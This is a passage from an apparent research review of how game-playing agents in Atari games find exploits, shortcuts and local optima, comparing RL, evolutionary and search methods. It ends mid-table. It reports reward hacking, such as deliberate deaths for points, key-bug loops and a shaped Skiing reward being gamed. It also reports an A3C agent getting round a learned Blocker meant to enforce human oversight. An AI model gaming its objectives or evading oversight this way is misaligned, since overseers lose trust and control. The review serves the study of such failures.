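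The list supports the idea that some games are more prone to exploits than others. Toromanoff's team named five games with scoring loops, and four of them are among the 60 that Bellemare and colleagues tested. Three of those four, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham, were already on the list of eight. If four games were picked at random from the 60, three or more would be on the list about 0.6% of the time.

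Still, the agents in the two studies were probably all related to DQN, so the overlap shows little about other kinds of algorithm. The 2016 list also gives no details, so the agents may have exploited the same games in different ways.

Scores from the same paper show how much the search method can matter even in a game with a known exploit. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey at the top of the screen. Three algorithms played it with sticky actions:

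| Algorithm | Average score in Kangaroo |
|---|---|
| DQN | 4,170 |
| A3C | 47 |
| A3C with an exploration bonus | 5,476 |

The bonus is an extra reward for seeing unfamiliar screens:

$$\beta\left(\hat N(x)+0.01\right)^{-1/2}$$

Here $\hat N(x)$ estimates how many times the agent has seen screen $x$. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in the A3C experiments, the agent receives 0.1 for a new screen and 0.001 for one it has seen 100 times.

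Plain A3C played Road Runner well, averaging 36,934 points, but it barely scored in Kangaroo and so had no chance to learn an exploit there. Adding the small bonus was enough for it to score in Kangaroo. The scores do not show how the successful agents earned their points, but they do show that an algorithm can play one game well and barely score in another.

### Dying on purpose in Road Runner

In Road Runner, a bird runs along a road, eats birdseed for points and tries to stay ahead of a coyote. Saunders and colleagues explain that an agent that dies at the right moment on level one has to repeat part of the level. Level two takes a long time to learn, and until the agent has learned it, it scores more by dying and replaying the easy part. They call this a local optimum in which a human player would never get stuck.

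They do not attribute it to a programming error, so it is best classed as an unintended strategy within the rules. It resembles the way Ecoffet's agents sacrificed lives in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent here was a version of A3C with memory, trained with a discount factor of 0.99 and without reward clipping.

The exploit was also hard to suppress in this experiment. Saunders and colleagues wanted to prevent every death on level one. A human watched the agent for the first four and a half hours and blocked actions that were about to kill it. A neural network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate the human and took over.

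An early version of the Blocker worked for about 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker was still preventing the usual form of the exploit, but the agent had found another form. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote. The Blocker presumably had too few examples of that position to detect the danger. In preliminary experiments, A3C had found other ways around an even earlier Blocker.

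The team then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000, compared with one every 200 without any oversight.

This is good evidence that the scoring rules drive the behaviour. When the team closed off one way of dying, the agent found another, because dying still earned points. But the evidence covers only one algorithm, A3C, and the trick might have a quite different value under an evolution strategy. If every deliberate death uses up a life, the agent gains points now but the game ends earlier. When the end is minutes away, discounting removes most of that later loss from A3C's objective, while an evolution strategy counts it in full.

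An agent can score well in Road Runner without the trick. Bellemare and colleagues also trained A3C with life-loss termination, so deliberate deaths could bring no reward. Those agents averaged 41,059 points.

### Keys and treasure in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is a much stricter test of whether an algorithm can reach an exploit. The player has to climb ladders, dodge a creature and fetch a key just to leave the first room. In experiments by Bellemare and colleagues, DQN and plain A3C both averaged less than one point. Neither could have found an exploit that begins later in the game, so their failure to use one should not count as missing it.

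Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, got much further with a tree search called GowU. Like Go-Explore, it saves game states and returns to them, and no network learns to play during the search. It runs 128 copies of the game in four groups and works roughly as follows:

1. Each copy picks a random action and mostly keeps to it for a short stretch of play.
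2. A copy that loses a life counts as dead.
3. The surviving copy with the highest score is the winner. If several are level, the one on the least familiar screen wins.
4. Every dead copy restarts from the winner's position, and from time to time the whole group does so.

During this search, GowU found a previously undocumented bug in the middle room of each level, where a skull rolls along a platform. If the agent is carrying a key when it jumps left from a rope on the right and touches the platform, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward without having used the key.

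The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick forever. Mhammedi and Cohan found that this trapped the search in one level. They added a visual check for the room and the jump, and treated any copy that earned a reward this way as dead.

GowU is particularly prone to such traps because a copy that gains even one extra reward becomes the winner, and other copies restart from its exact position. Canonical ES, by comparison, moves its parameters only slightly towards a single record-scoring offspring. The GowU search used sticky actions, but these offered little protection because GowU can exploit a bug that works only occasionally by saving the attempt that succeeded.

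Waiting for the key to return can raise the score even without the bug. Mhammedi and Cohan used PPO to train neural networks from the routes the search had found. Some of the best networks learned to move back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key returned, which can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms. The networks averaged 196,312 points over ten experiments, and the best experiment reached 263,111.

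Salimans and Chen had already documented the reappearing key in 2018. Mhammedi and Cohan call it a feature of the game rather than a bug, because some levels require the key from the first room more than once. If so, the designers meant the key to return, but they may not have expected players to spend the game waiting for it. The tactic therefore falls between clever play and an unintended strategy.

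A third exploit uses the treasure room at the end of a level, where an agent can stay and collect 1,000 points again and again by repeating a particular sequence of actions. Mhammedi and Cohan describe this exploit as well known. Ecoffet's team had also found a bug involving the treasure room, which may or may not be the same one.

Montezuma's Revenge therefore fits the idea that some games have many exploits, but it gives less support to the idea that different algorithms find the same ones. The tree search found the middle-room bug, while the clearest account of agents scoring repeatedly from the reappearing key concerns networks trained with PPO.

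### Evolved players

Most of these cases involve reinforcement learning or tree search. Evolutionary methods have played many of the same games, but published accounts of them usually focus on scores.

In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) made strategies easier to inspect by evolving short computer programs instead of neural networks. Each program has up to 40 steps, such as taking an average or comparing two values, and turns the colours on the screen into a preference for each joystick action. Specifying a program for a game with all 18 actions takes 178 numbers, compared with 1.7 million for the network of Chrabaszcz and colleagues.

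The search keeps one program as the current best. In every generation, the algorithm makes nine altered copies of it, has each copy play the game, and replaces the best program with any copy that scores at least as well. A program that finds an exploit can therefore be replaced only by one with an equal or higher score. The whole search uses 10,000 evaluations, which canonical ES would use in 13 iterations.

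Many of these tiny programs competed with much larger systems. Wilson and colleagues report that the best ones use simple but effective strategies, which suggests that some Atari games reward behaviour that requires very little understanding of the screen. However, a simple strategy is not necessarily an exploit, since a designer may have expected beginners to stand in a safe corner and shoot.

They also describe a 2014 study in which Hausknecht and colleagues trained players for 61 games with several evolutionary methods, including HyperNEAT, which evolves neural networks. Some networks received the pixels on the screen, others a list of the objects on it, and others only random noise that was the same in each game. The noise contained no information about the game, yet networks that received it did best in seven games, while those that received the pixels did best in only five.

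A network fed the same noise in every game can still learn a fixed sequence of actions, and the Brute also plays this way. The two very different algorithms found the same shortcut, but it exploits how ALE runs the games rather than any one game's scoring.

### Shortcuts in modified games

More recently, researchers have changed games after training to find out what agents have learned. They look for shortcuts, in which an agent relies on a cue that happens to accompany success. Unlike an agent that uses an exploit, an agent that takes a shortcut may play exactly as the designers intended. If every algorithm came to depend on the same easy cue in a game, that would support the idea that the game shapes what algorithms learn.

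In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent provides such a cue. It moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its position indicates where the ball is. Earlier work had shown that agents use the opponent's paddle to judge the height of the ball, and play worse when the paddle is hidden or moves differently. Images showing which parts of the screen influence the agent are misleading here, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles.

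*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a set of 50 variations on 16 games for experiments of this kind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, expanded the set to more than 200 variations, most of which make the games easier. Each variation overwrites parts of the game's memory as it runs. In their version of Pong, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is flying towards the agent. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stop. In Kangaroo, the monkeys and coconuts that can kill the player disappear.

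The team tested DQN, several of its variants, the policy-gradient method PPO, and IMPALA, which uses a more elaborate network. Other agents received a list of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. All the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions.

Every algorithm scored significantly lower over a set of about 30 variations of 17 games. A closer comparison used 15 games with one simplified version each:

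| Player | Result on the 15 simplified games |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | Lost more than half its performance in 10 games |
| Other agents that saw the raw picture | Lost even more than IMPALA |
| SCoBots, agents that use objects and decision trees | Lost less than 30% in 9 games |
| Human players | Improved in 13 games, did worse in 2 |

About 130 people took part in the human study. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. They did slightly worse on the Bank Heist variation and clearly worse on the Ms. Pac-Man variation, which has a different maze. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, their performance fell less than the agents' did.

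Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts, whichever algorithm trained them. Large drops in performance were widespread when the games were modified, but they do not prove that the agents share shortcuts. An agent may fail in a modified game because it depended on a particular cue or because the screen looks unlike anything it saw in training, and agents trained by different algorithms can fail for different reasons. Since nearly all the agents did badly in most games, their shared failure is little evidence of what each had learned.

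Blüml and colleagues describe specific shortcuts only in Pong and Kangaroo. In Kangaroo, agents prefer killing enemies to rescuing the joey. This matches two earlier observations. In 2016, Kangaroo was listed among the games with score exploits, and Toromanoff's agent never tried to leave the first level. Kangaroo is the best example of different deep reinforcement learning agents neglecting the same goal.

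The comparison is a limited test of the wider claim, partly because it did not include evolutionary methods. IMPALA and the decision trees also coped best, which suggests that the kind of network matters more than the learning algorithm. A supporter of the game view would have expected small differences between agents, whatever their design.

### Which algorithms found what

The table lists the behaviours that have a reasonably clear account. "No known search" means no one is known to have checked. "Unsettled" means an algorithm played the game, but the available evidence does not show whether it used the trick.

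| Behaviour | Evolutionary methods | Deep reinforcement learning | Search methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: tunnel through the wall | Found: canonical ES | Found: DQN | No known search |
| Q\*bert: jump with Coily and blinking pyramid | Found: canonical ES | Unsettled | Unsettled: Go-Explore |
| Road Runner: deliberate death | No known search | Found: A3C | No known search |
| Space Invaders: slit in the barriers | No known search | Looked for, not found: Double DQN | No known search |
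| Kangaroo: scoring loop on level one | No known search | Found: relatives of DQN | No known search |
| Montezuma's Revenge: waiting for the key | No known search | Found: PPO | Unsettled: GowU |
| Montezuma's Revenge: middle-room bug | No known search | No known search | Found: GowU |
| Predictable games: memorised actions | Found: networks fed with noise | Looked for, not found: DQN | Found: the Brute |

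The last entry for DQN refers to Machado's test with sticky actions, in which DQN kept most of its score.

More than one family of algorithm found the Breakout tunnel and the memorised actions. The tunnel is probably clever play, and the memorised actions exploit the emulator's predictability. No bug exploit in the table is confirmed to have been found by two families. This is a serious gap in the case for the view that the game decides, although it reflects a lack of searches more than failed searches, since only two entries record that somebody looked for a behaviour and did not find it.

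Researchers rarely record failures to find an exploit, which also makes shared exploits look more common than they may be. Suppose 20 teams train different algorithms on a game with an exploit, and each has a 10% chance of finding it. There is a 61% chance that at least two teams will find it. If only the successful teams report it, readers will learn that several algorithms found the exploit but not that most of the teams missed it.

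Lehman and colleagues' collection has this problem by design. They asked for anecdotes about surprising results, chose the best of 90 submissions, and called the selection a "greatest hits" collection. They did not ask how many experiments had produced no surprises, and nobody could have answered that reliably.

But exploits also go unreported. Lehman et al. point out that researchers tend to see them as a frustrating distraction, fix the bug and tell the story only to colleagues. Sometimes researchers filter exploits out as part of the experiment. When Mhammedi and Cohan evaluated their networks, they discarded any game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, to keep the treasure-room exploit from inflating the results. This makes their scores a fairer measure of skill, but readers can't tell from them how often PPO would have stayed in the treasure room.

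## What the Deep GA and Atari Zoo comparisons found

Two studies from Uber AI Labs compare evolutionary methods with deep reinforcement learning on the same 13 Atari games, which do not include Q\*bert. The Deep GA study (2017) compares scores. The Atari Zoo (2018) also compares behaviour, which is more useful for tracing exploits because an exploit and ordinary good play can earn the same score.

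### Scores from three papers

Such and colleagues trained the Deep GA five times on each game, for a billion game frames per run. They averaged the score of each run's best network over 200 evaluation games and reported the median of the five runs. They took DQN's scores from the paper that introduced Rainbow, and the scores of A3C and OpenAI ES from Salimans and colleagues. They also ran a random search, which draws networks the same way as the GA's first generation and keeps the best one, without altering any.

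| Game | Deep GA | Deep GA, 6 billion frames | Random search | OpenAI ES | DQN | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 4,536 | 6,220 | 1,164 | 370 | 797 | 191 |
| Skiing | −6,502 | −5,541 | −7,679 | −15,443 | −13,062 | −10,911 |
| Venture | 969 | 1,422 | 488 | 760 | 163 | 23 |
| Kangaroo | 3,790 | 11,254 | 1,099 | 11,200 | 7,259 | 94 |
| Seaquest | 798 | 850 | 503 | 1,390 | 5,861 | 2,355 |
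| Atlantis | 76,273 | 129,167 | 26,371 | 1,267,410 | 279,987 | 911,091 |

Excluding the longer GA runs, A3C had the best score in four of the 13 games, and DQN, OpenAI ES and the Deep GA each had the best score in three. No family dominates, but the comparison is rough. DQN learned from 200 million frames instead of a billion. A3C's evaluation games began from positions in human play, while the other methods' games began with no-ops. The Deep GA also used a larger network than the ES of Salimans and colleagues. Nine of the 13 games were chosen because ES had done especially well or badly in them.

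Some rows may reflect the rules of the test more than the quality of play. In Atlantis, the Deep GA's training games ended after 20,000 frames, or 5.6 minutes, whereas games in the Rainbow paper could last 30 minutes, long enough for an agent that never dies to score about five times as much. In Kangaroo, where several agents are known to loop on the first level, OpenAI ES and the longer GA runs scored within 54 points of each other. They may have found the same loop or rescued the joey equally often.

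### An igloo built by chance

In Frostbite, the player jumps between rows of moving icebergs to build an igloo brick by brick, then enters it for a large bonus. One network from the random search does this competently. It jumps down four rows and back up three times, using 17 actions, and heads straight for the finished igloo. It then does the same on a harder level, picking up food on the way. It scored 3,620 points in that game, and its median over 200 further games was 3,170. DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training.

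Such and colleagues ran the 200 games to check that the network had not memorised one lucky sequence. The check is weaker than it appears, because starting each game with up to 30 no-ops allows at most 31 different starts. The network was also a lucky find by the standards of random search, which scored only 1,164 in the main comparison.

The designers intended players to build igloos, so this strategy is not an exploit. It shows that an algorithm can miss a good strategy that other methods find easily. Reward clipping might partly explain DQN's failure, since it makes the igloo bonus worth no more than any small reward. But OpenAI ES does not clip rewards, and it still scored only 370 points.

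The search method is therefore the better explanation for the gap between ES and random search, though differences in the networks may also have contributed. ES explores around one set of parameters at a time, while random search picks a new starting point for every network. Felipe Such and colleagues suggest that good policies are unexpectedly common near where networks start out. In Skiing and Venture, the Deep GA's median had passed DQN's final score by the first generation, before any selection had taken place.

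### The Skiing record

The Deep GA scored −6,502 in Skiing, which was the highest score that Such and colleagues knew of and beat every DQN variant in the Rainbow paper. They do not describe how the agent skied, but the game's rules limit how it could have reached that score.

The player steers a skier downhill through a series of gates as fast as possible. Each missed gate adds five seconds, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021) reports that the agent loses a little reward at every step for elapsed time and receives the penalty for all missed gates at the end. A nearly perfect run takes about 500 decisions, or 33 seconds.

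If one point is a hundredth of a second, a score of −6,502 is about 65 seconds including penalties. The agent could have skied at nearly top speed and missed about six gates, or taken twice as long and missed none. Neither would be much of a shortcut, because the designers set the penalty for a missed gate and the score measures exactly what they asked players to minimise. The record is therefore probably not an exploit, although only a recording of the run could show how the agent earned it.

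It was probably not expert skiing either, since *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) names Agent57, from 2020, as the first deep reinforcement learning agent known to reach human performance in Skiing. Agent57's best run needed 43.5 billion steps.

Training settings explain the difficulty for reinforcement learning unusually well. Each decision lasts four frames and costs about 6.7 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the cost of never finishing is

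$$\frac{6.7}{1-0.99} \approx 670$$

points, while two missed gates cost 1,000 as soon as the skier crosses the line. By the agent's own reckoning, it should stay on the slope forever. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* describes this effect: with a low discount factor, the agent prefers to ski slowly because that postpones the penalty. It can take some 4,500 decisions to get down. The paper recommends a factor of at least about 1 − 1/500, or 0.998, and notes that even this may not be enough.

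Clipping sets the final penalty to −1 however many gates the skier has missed, so the agent has no reason to steer through them. DQN's score of −13,062 is consistent with a skier racing straight to the bottom and missing about 19 gates, but a slower run with fewer misses could produce the same score.

Reward clipping and discounting can explain why DQN and A3C did badly in Skiing, but not why OpenAI ES, which uses neither, had the worst score of all. It did much worse than the GA and also worse than random search.

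Gradient-based learning can also master Skiing once the agent gets useful feedback sooner. The agent in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* learns to estimate how much each earlier state contributed to a later reward, and trains on those estimates alone. It solved the game in fewer than 1.5 billion steps.

Adding rewards by hand is riskier. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gave a Skiing agent extra reward based on its horizontal distance from the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between them, a shortcut that exploited the added reward rather than the game's score. The paper then added a reward for speed to try to correct this.

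### How the Atari Zoo compares behaviour

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) brings together agents trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three training runs for each algorithm and game. A2C and IMPALA use policy gradients. DQN, Rainbow and Ape-X learn the values of actions, and Ape-X is a version of DQN that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The other two algorithms are OpenAI ES and the Deep GA. All seven use the same arrangement of three convolutional layers, which scan the screen with small filters. This removes one difference that had affected the 2017 scores.

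The simplest tool is a grid of videos with a column for each algorithm and a row for each training run. A researcher can see at a glance whether three runs of the same algorithm play alike, and whether another algorithm plays like them.

The second tool maps the console's memory. The Atari's 128 bytes (1,024 bits) record the true state of the game, including things that are hard to see on the screen. The software takes these bits from every frame, reduces them to 50 numbers and uses t-SNE to place each frame as a dot on a flat map, with similar states close together. All the agents for a game share one map, so overlapping dots from different agents mean that those agents reached similar situations. The distance between clusters is less informative, because t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours.

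The third tool is an image classifier that looks at a single grey frame and guesses which algorithm was playing. Such and colleagues trained one classifier per game on 80% of the frames and tested it on the rest. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of a classifier's attributions to an algorithm that are correct. Recall, $R$, is the share of that algorithm's frames that the classifier identifies. If a classifier attributes 100 frames to A2C, 80 of them correctly, and A2C produced 160 frames in all, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.62. Random guessing among seven equally common algorithms would give an F1 of about 0.14.

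### Out of oxygen

In the Seaquest video grid, all three runs of A2C, OpenAI ES and the Deep GA settle into shooting from the sea floor and never surfacing for oxygen, as Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw in most of their ES runs. Such and colleagues report more sophisticated play from the value-based agents, but Ape-X is the only one they explicitly describe as surfacing. It repeats a series of moves to refill its oxygen. One of Rainbow's filters responds to blinking objects, including the oxygen meter when oxygen runs low.

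The other two tools gave similar results. A2C and OpenAI ES occupy the same region of the memory map, while Ape-X occupies another. The classifier most often confused A2C, OpenAI ES and the Deep GA with one another.

A2C learns by gradients, as DQN does, but in this game it behaved like the two evolutionary methods. All three use direct policy search, in which an algorithm adjusts its behaviour directly, though only two use evolution. Such and colleagues suggest that greedy policy searches may settle for poor solutions that an algorithm can avoid by learning the value of each action. Surfacing interrupts the shooting, so a policy that starts surfacing may lose points at first. A value-based agent can learn from a few accidental trips that surfacing is worthwhile before it changes its routine.

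Three quite different algorithms found the same bad solution, as we would expect if exploits depended on the game. But the value-based agents escaped it, which suggests that the search method also matters. This counts against treating evolution and reinforcement learning as opposites when explaining exploits.

IMPALA complicates this division. It is a policy-gradient method like A2C, but Such and colleagues do not list it among the algorithms whose agents run out of oxygen in Seaquest, and they do not describe how it plays the game. If its agents do surface, then direct policy search does not explain the failure to surface either. IMPALA's training ended each episode at the first lost life, which would have increased the penalty for suffocating.

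### What the classifier and the filters add

In most games, a single frame is usually enough to identify the algorithm. The mean F1 score reached 0.96 in Amidar, Asterix, Asteroids, Venture and Zaxxon. It was 0.88 in Seaquest and lowest in Atlantis, at 0.73.

High F1 scores do not prove that each algorithm has its own strategy. The screen shows the score and the stage of the game, so a classifier could partly be separating strong players from weak ones. Such and colleagues also describe setting aside a share of the frames for testing, rather than whole training runs. If frames from one game were on both sides of this split, a classifier could learn to recognise that game. Testing the classifier on a training run left out of its training data would show whether each algorithm has a recognisable way of playing.

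The agents' screens are harder to tell apart in Atlantis than in any other game, even though OpenAI ES had almost 17 times as many points as the Deep GA in the earlier scores. The agents may play similarly but survive for different lengths of time, though neither study tested this.

The networks' internals suggest a different grouping, based on whether the networks were trained with gradients or evolved. The first layer of a gradient-trained network sometimes contains edge-detecting filters, and it gives the newest of its four input frames more weight than the older ones. Filters in evolved networks are less regular and don't favour the newest frame. Such and colleagues found a neuron in Ape-X that responds to submarines, but none as specialised in ES or the Deep GA.

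A2C thus has filters like DQN's but behaves like the Deep GA in Seaquest. How an algorithm changed its network was a good guide to what the network looked like inside, but it did not reliably predict whether the submarine would surface for air.

Such and colleagues also added random noise to the convolutional weights of trained agents. They expected evolved agents to withstand it best, because Lehman and colleagues had found that ES produced the most robust walking robots. In fact, A2C and IMPALA held up somewhat better than the others, although no trend was clear-cut. This weakens the argument that evolution strategies avoid fragile exploits because they favour robust policies, at least for Atari games.

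### How far the settings explain Seaquest

The Zoo standardised the networks but not the training. Such and colleagues imported the DQN and Rainbow agents from *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, and trained the others themselves. They ran A2C for 400 million frames and list five of its settings, but not whether they clipped rewards or how they handled lost lives. IMPALA clipped rewards and ended an episode when a life was lost.

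The team trained Ape-X itself, so the Seaquest contrast does not depend entirely on the imported agents. A2C and Ape-X both used a discount factor of 0.99, so discounting alone cannot explain why only one of them is known to surface. But they differed in many other ways, and the difference between policy search and value learning is only one possible cause.

The best evidence that these failures depend on the settings comes from another Uber study, *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017), which trained OpenAI ES on Seaquest five times. The median score stalled early at 960, with a submarine that never came up for air. Conti and colleagues note that Salimans and colleagues used the same algorithm with other settings and did not get stuck this way. The Zoo's ES used the same noise level, learning rate and number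 of offspring as Conti's, so its three failures are not independent evidence about evolution strategies in general.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues' experiments add a second evolution strategy and a re-implementation of the first:

| Algorithm | Seaquest scores | Reported behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ES, Conti and colleagues | Median 960 | Never surfaces |
| OpenAI ES, Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 960; 1,040; 1,424 | Most ES runs dive and suffocate |
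| Canonical ES, Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 947; 1,203; 2,850 | Most ES runs dive and suffocate |
| OpenAI ES, Salimans and colleagues | 1,390 | Avoids this trap |

Two laboratories reported scores of exactly 960, so the same routine probably appeared in both. One canonical run scored nearly three times as much. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not describe that run separately, so its agent may have learned to surface or may just have shot more accurately.

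### Enduro

In Enduro, most of the runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues got stuck driving down the middle of the road and bouncing off other cars. The three canonical ES runs averaged 87, 77 and 69 points, and the three OpenAI ES runs averaged 115, 80 and 58. Both algorithms found this solution easily because it needs no complex behaviour and scores much higher than random play.

The Deep GA did no better, scoring 60 points after a billion frames and 80 after six billion, while DQN scored 729. As in Seaquest, a value-based method beat direct policy search, and A3C's score of −82 fits this pattern. But A3C scored below even random search, which got 36, so it was not bouncing off cars as successfully as the evolved drivers. Without a description of its driving, the score alone does not show whether A3C found the same local optimum.

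### Rewarding new behaviour

Conti and colleagues tested whether an evolution strategy could escape the sea floor if it had a reason to try something new. They kept an archive of the behaviour of earlier networks and gave each offspring a novelty score, the average distance between its own behaviour and the ten most similar entries in the archive. They then updated the parameters with a mixture of reward and novelty:

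$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[w F_i + (1-w)N_i\right]\epsilon_i$$

Here $F_i$ is the offspring's rank by game score and $N_i$ its rank by novelty. With $w = 1$ this is ordinary OpenAI ES. NS-ES uses only novelty ($w = 0$), and NSR-ES gives both equal weight. NSRA-ES starts with reward alone and shifts towards novelty whenever progress stalls. Each of the three novelty-seeking versions also maintains three networks instead of one, so that the networks can explore in different directions.

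NS-ES learned to surface in all five runs, although it ignored the score. Its median score was only 1,044.5, slightly above the 960 of ordinary ES. NSR-ES reached 2,329.7 because it surfaced and also shot enemies well. These results are the clearest confirmation that ES gets trapped at the sea floor. The networks could represent a better policy, and an evolution strategy found one once its objective changed.

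NSRA-ES was at first stuck at 960. It lowered $w$ by 0.05 after every 50 generations without improvement, so $w$ could fall at most four times in 200 generations, to 0.8. When Conti and colleagues adjusted $w$ every ten generations instead, the algorithm escaped and matched NSR-ES.

Their novelty measure may have helped partly by rewarding survival. It compares the console's memory in two games at every step and adds up the differences. If one game is shorter, its last state is reused for each remaining step, so a longer game tends to look more novel. A submarine that surfaces lives longer, which tends to raise its novelty score. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which helped in some games and not in others. A measure that corrected for length would show how much of the escape came from trying new behaviour.

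NSR-ES also beat ordinary ES in the four other games where the team had seen ES converge too early. In Frostbite, the median score was 367 for ES, 2,979 for NSR-ES and 3,785 for NSRA-ES. In Q\*bert, the median rose only from 1,075 to 1,400, with no sign of a million-point bug. But these are medians of five runs, so two runs could have found the bug without changing the median.

In most games without such a trap, NSR-ES did worse than ordinary ES. Pressure to behave differently helps an algorithm leave a local optimum but otherwise lowers its score. This pressure could help it find an exploit far from ordinary play, but could also lead it away from one it has already found.

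### Other comparisons across algorithms

Many comparisons between evolutionary and gradient-based players still rely on scores. Wilson and colleagues compared their evolved programs with published results from other papers, as the Deep GA study had done. A Leiden thesis by Mone tested DQN, A2C and PPO on five Atari games against weight-agnostic networks, whose structure is meant to produce the right behaviour whatever the connection weights. Such tests can rank the algorithms, but they reveal an exploit only if it produces an extraordinary score.

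Captions on a page from the University of Texas at Austin describe an evolved Pong player with an "exploitative return" that its opponent cannot keep up with, and an evolved Asteroids player that sits in the middle of the screen and never uses its engine. It would be interesting to look for the Pong trick in DQN, since nearly every algorithm has played Pong.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) reports how agents' scores in Amidar changed when the player's character looked different. The score of MDQN, a value-based method, fell from 750 to 92, and that of PPO, a policy-gradient method, fell from 566 to 163. Agents that received binary masks, which are simplified pictures of where the objects are, scored 525 before the change and 535 after it. In this test, how the agent saw the screen mattered more than whether it learned values or adjusted its policy directly.

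## Whether DQN and A3C really missed the Q*bert bug

The 2018 experiment does not show that deep reinforcement learning missed the blinking-pyramid bug in Q\*bert, though people often tell the story that way. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained only evolution strategies. They write that visual inspection showed significant differences between the solutions found by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning, but the only reinforcement learning strategy they describe is the Breakout tunnel, which their own agent also used. Lehman and colleagues retell the Q\*bert case as an anecdote about evolution and do not mention a check on DQN or A3C either.

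The idea that those algorithms missed the bug comes from published scores. Neither had reported anything close to a million points in Q\*bert.

### What DQN and A3C scored

Mnih and colleagues list the scores of A3C, DQN and several variants of DQN. Gorila runs DQN on about 100 machines, and the double, prioritized and dueling versions improve the algorithm. Each game started from a position taken from human play and lasted up to 30 minutes. The table's last two columns convert each score into the equivalent number of first-level rounds without extras, at 3,625 points each, and of Coily's falls, at 500 points each.

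| Algorithm | Average score in Q\*bert | Equivalent in rounds | Equivalent in falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,590 | 1.3 | 9 |
| Gorila | 7,090 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Double DQN | 11,021 | 3.0 | 22 |
| Prioritized DQN | 11,277 | 3.1 | 23 |
| Dueling DQN | 14,176 | 3.9 | 28 |
| A3C, one day of training | 13,752 | 3.8 | 28 |
| A3C, four days | 15,149 | 4.2 | 30 |
| A3C with memory, four days | 21,308 | 5.9 | 43 |

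A3C scored about as well as the evolution strategy runs that did not find the bug. The best of those runs averaged 16,673 points with canonical ES and 12,775 with OpenAI ES. The apparent gap between evolution and reinforcement learning in Q*bert therefore comes from a single training run.

The scores do rule out frequent use of the blinking pyramid in these tests. If a successful game earns 981,000 points, as it seems to have done for the canonical agent, then one success in 100 games adds almost 10,000 points to the average. A3C with memory could therefore have succeeded in at most two games in 100, and DQN in fewer than one in 200.

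But this test was poorly suited to detecting the bug. The canonical agent reached the glitch by completing the first pyramid in a particular way, and it failed in 22 of 30 games after just a short delay at the start. An agent that starts in the middle of a human player's game may never get to use such a routine. The A3C agents could have been able to trigger the glitch from the normal starting position without doing so in this test.

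Mnih and colleagues also tested the final network from each run, so an agent that found the bug and then lost it would not show up in the table. That can happen, since at least one canonical ES player got worse between the first and the fifth hour. Toromanoff and colleagues say that the DQN and Rainbow papers report the best network found during training, and they criticise this practice because it inflates scores. However, it also makes exploits easier to spot, because a network that scores a million points only briefly is more likely to end up in the results.

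The jump with Coily is harder to rule out. An agent could reach even the best score in the table with only 43 falls in half an hour, or one every 42 seconds. An agent that had mastered the jump should have scored much higher, because it would rarely die and could keep going until time ran out. But an agent that occasionally managed the jump while otherwise playing normally could have any of these scores.

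### The 50 runs of A3C

The best evidence that A3C missed the bug comes from a different experiment in the same paper. To test how sensitive their algorithms were, Mnih and colleagues trained A3C 50 times on Q\*bert, each time with a newly randomized network and a learning rate drawn at random between 0.0001 and 0.01. They did the same with three value-based algorithms, for a total of 200 runs on the game.

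They plot the score of every run and report that a wide range of learning rates worked well, but they do not mention any run that stood out. A run that averaged 263,242 points, as the best canonical one did, would have scored more than ten times the best A3C score in the table, and it is hard to believe nobody would have remarked on it.

If none of the 50 A3C runs found the bug, the chance of finding it in a single run is probably below 6%. With a higher chance, 50 misses in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Some of the learning rates were probably useless, and if only half the runs used a workable one, the limit rises to 11%.

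That is well below the one in three that the canonical ES runs suggest, though the one in three is itself very uncertain. The lower figure applies to A3C as Mnih and colleagues set it up, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a smaller network than Chrabaszcz and colleagues used.

### One hit in six runs

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three canonical ES players and three OpenAI ES players, and only one of the six, a canonical ES player, found the blinking pyramid. If the two algorithms were equally good at finding it, a single success would still come from canonical ES half the time, so this result is little evidence that canonical ES is better at finding bugs.

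If a run finds the bug with probability $p$, then $n$ runs all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

and the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Chance that one run finds the bug | Chance that three runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
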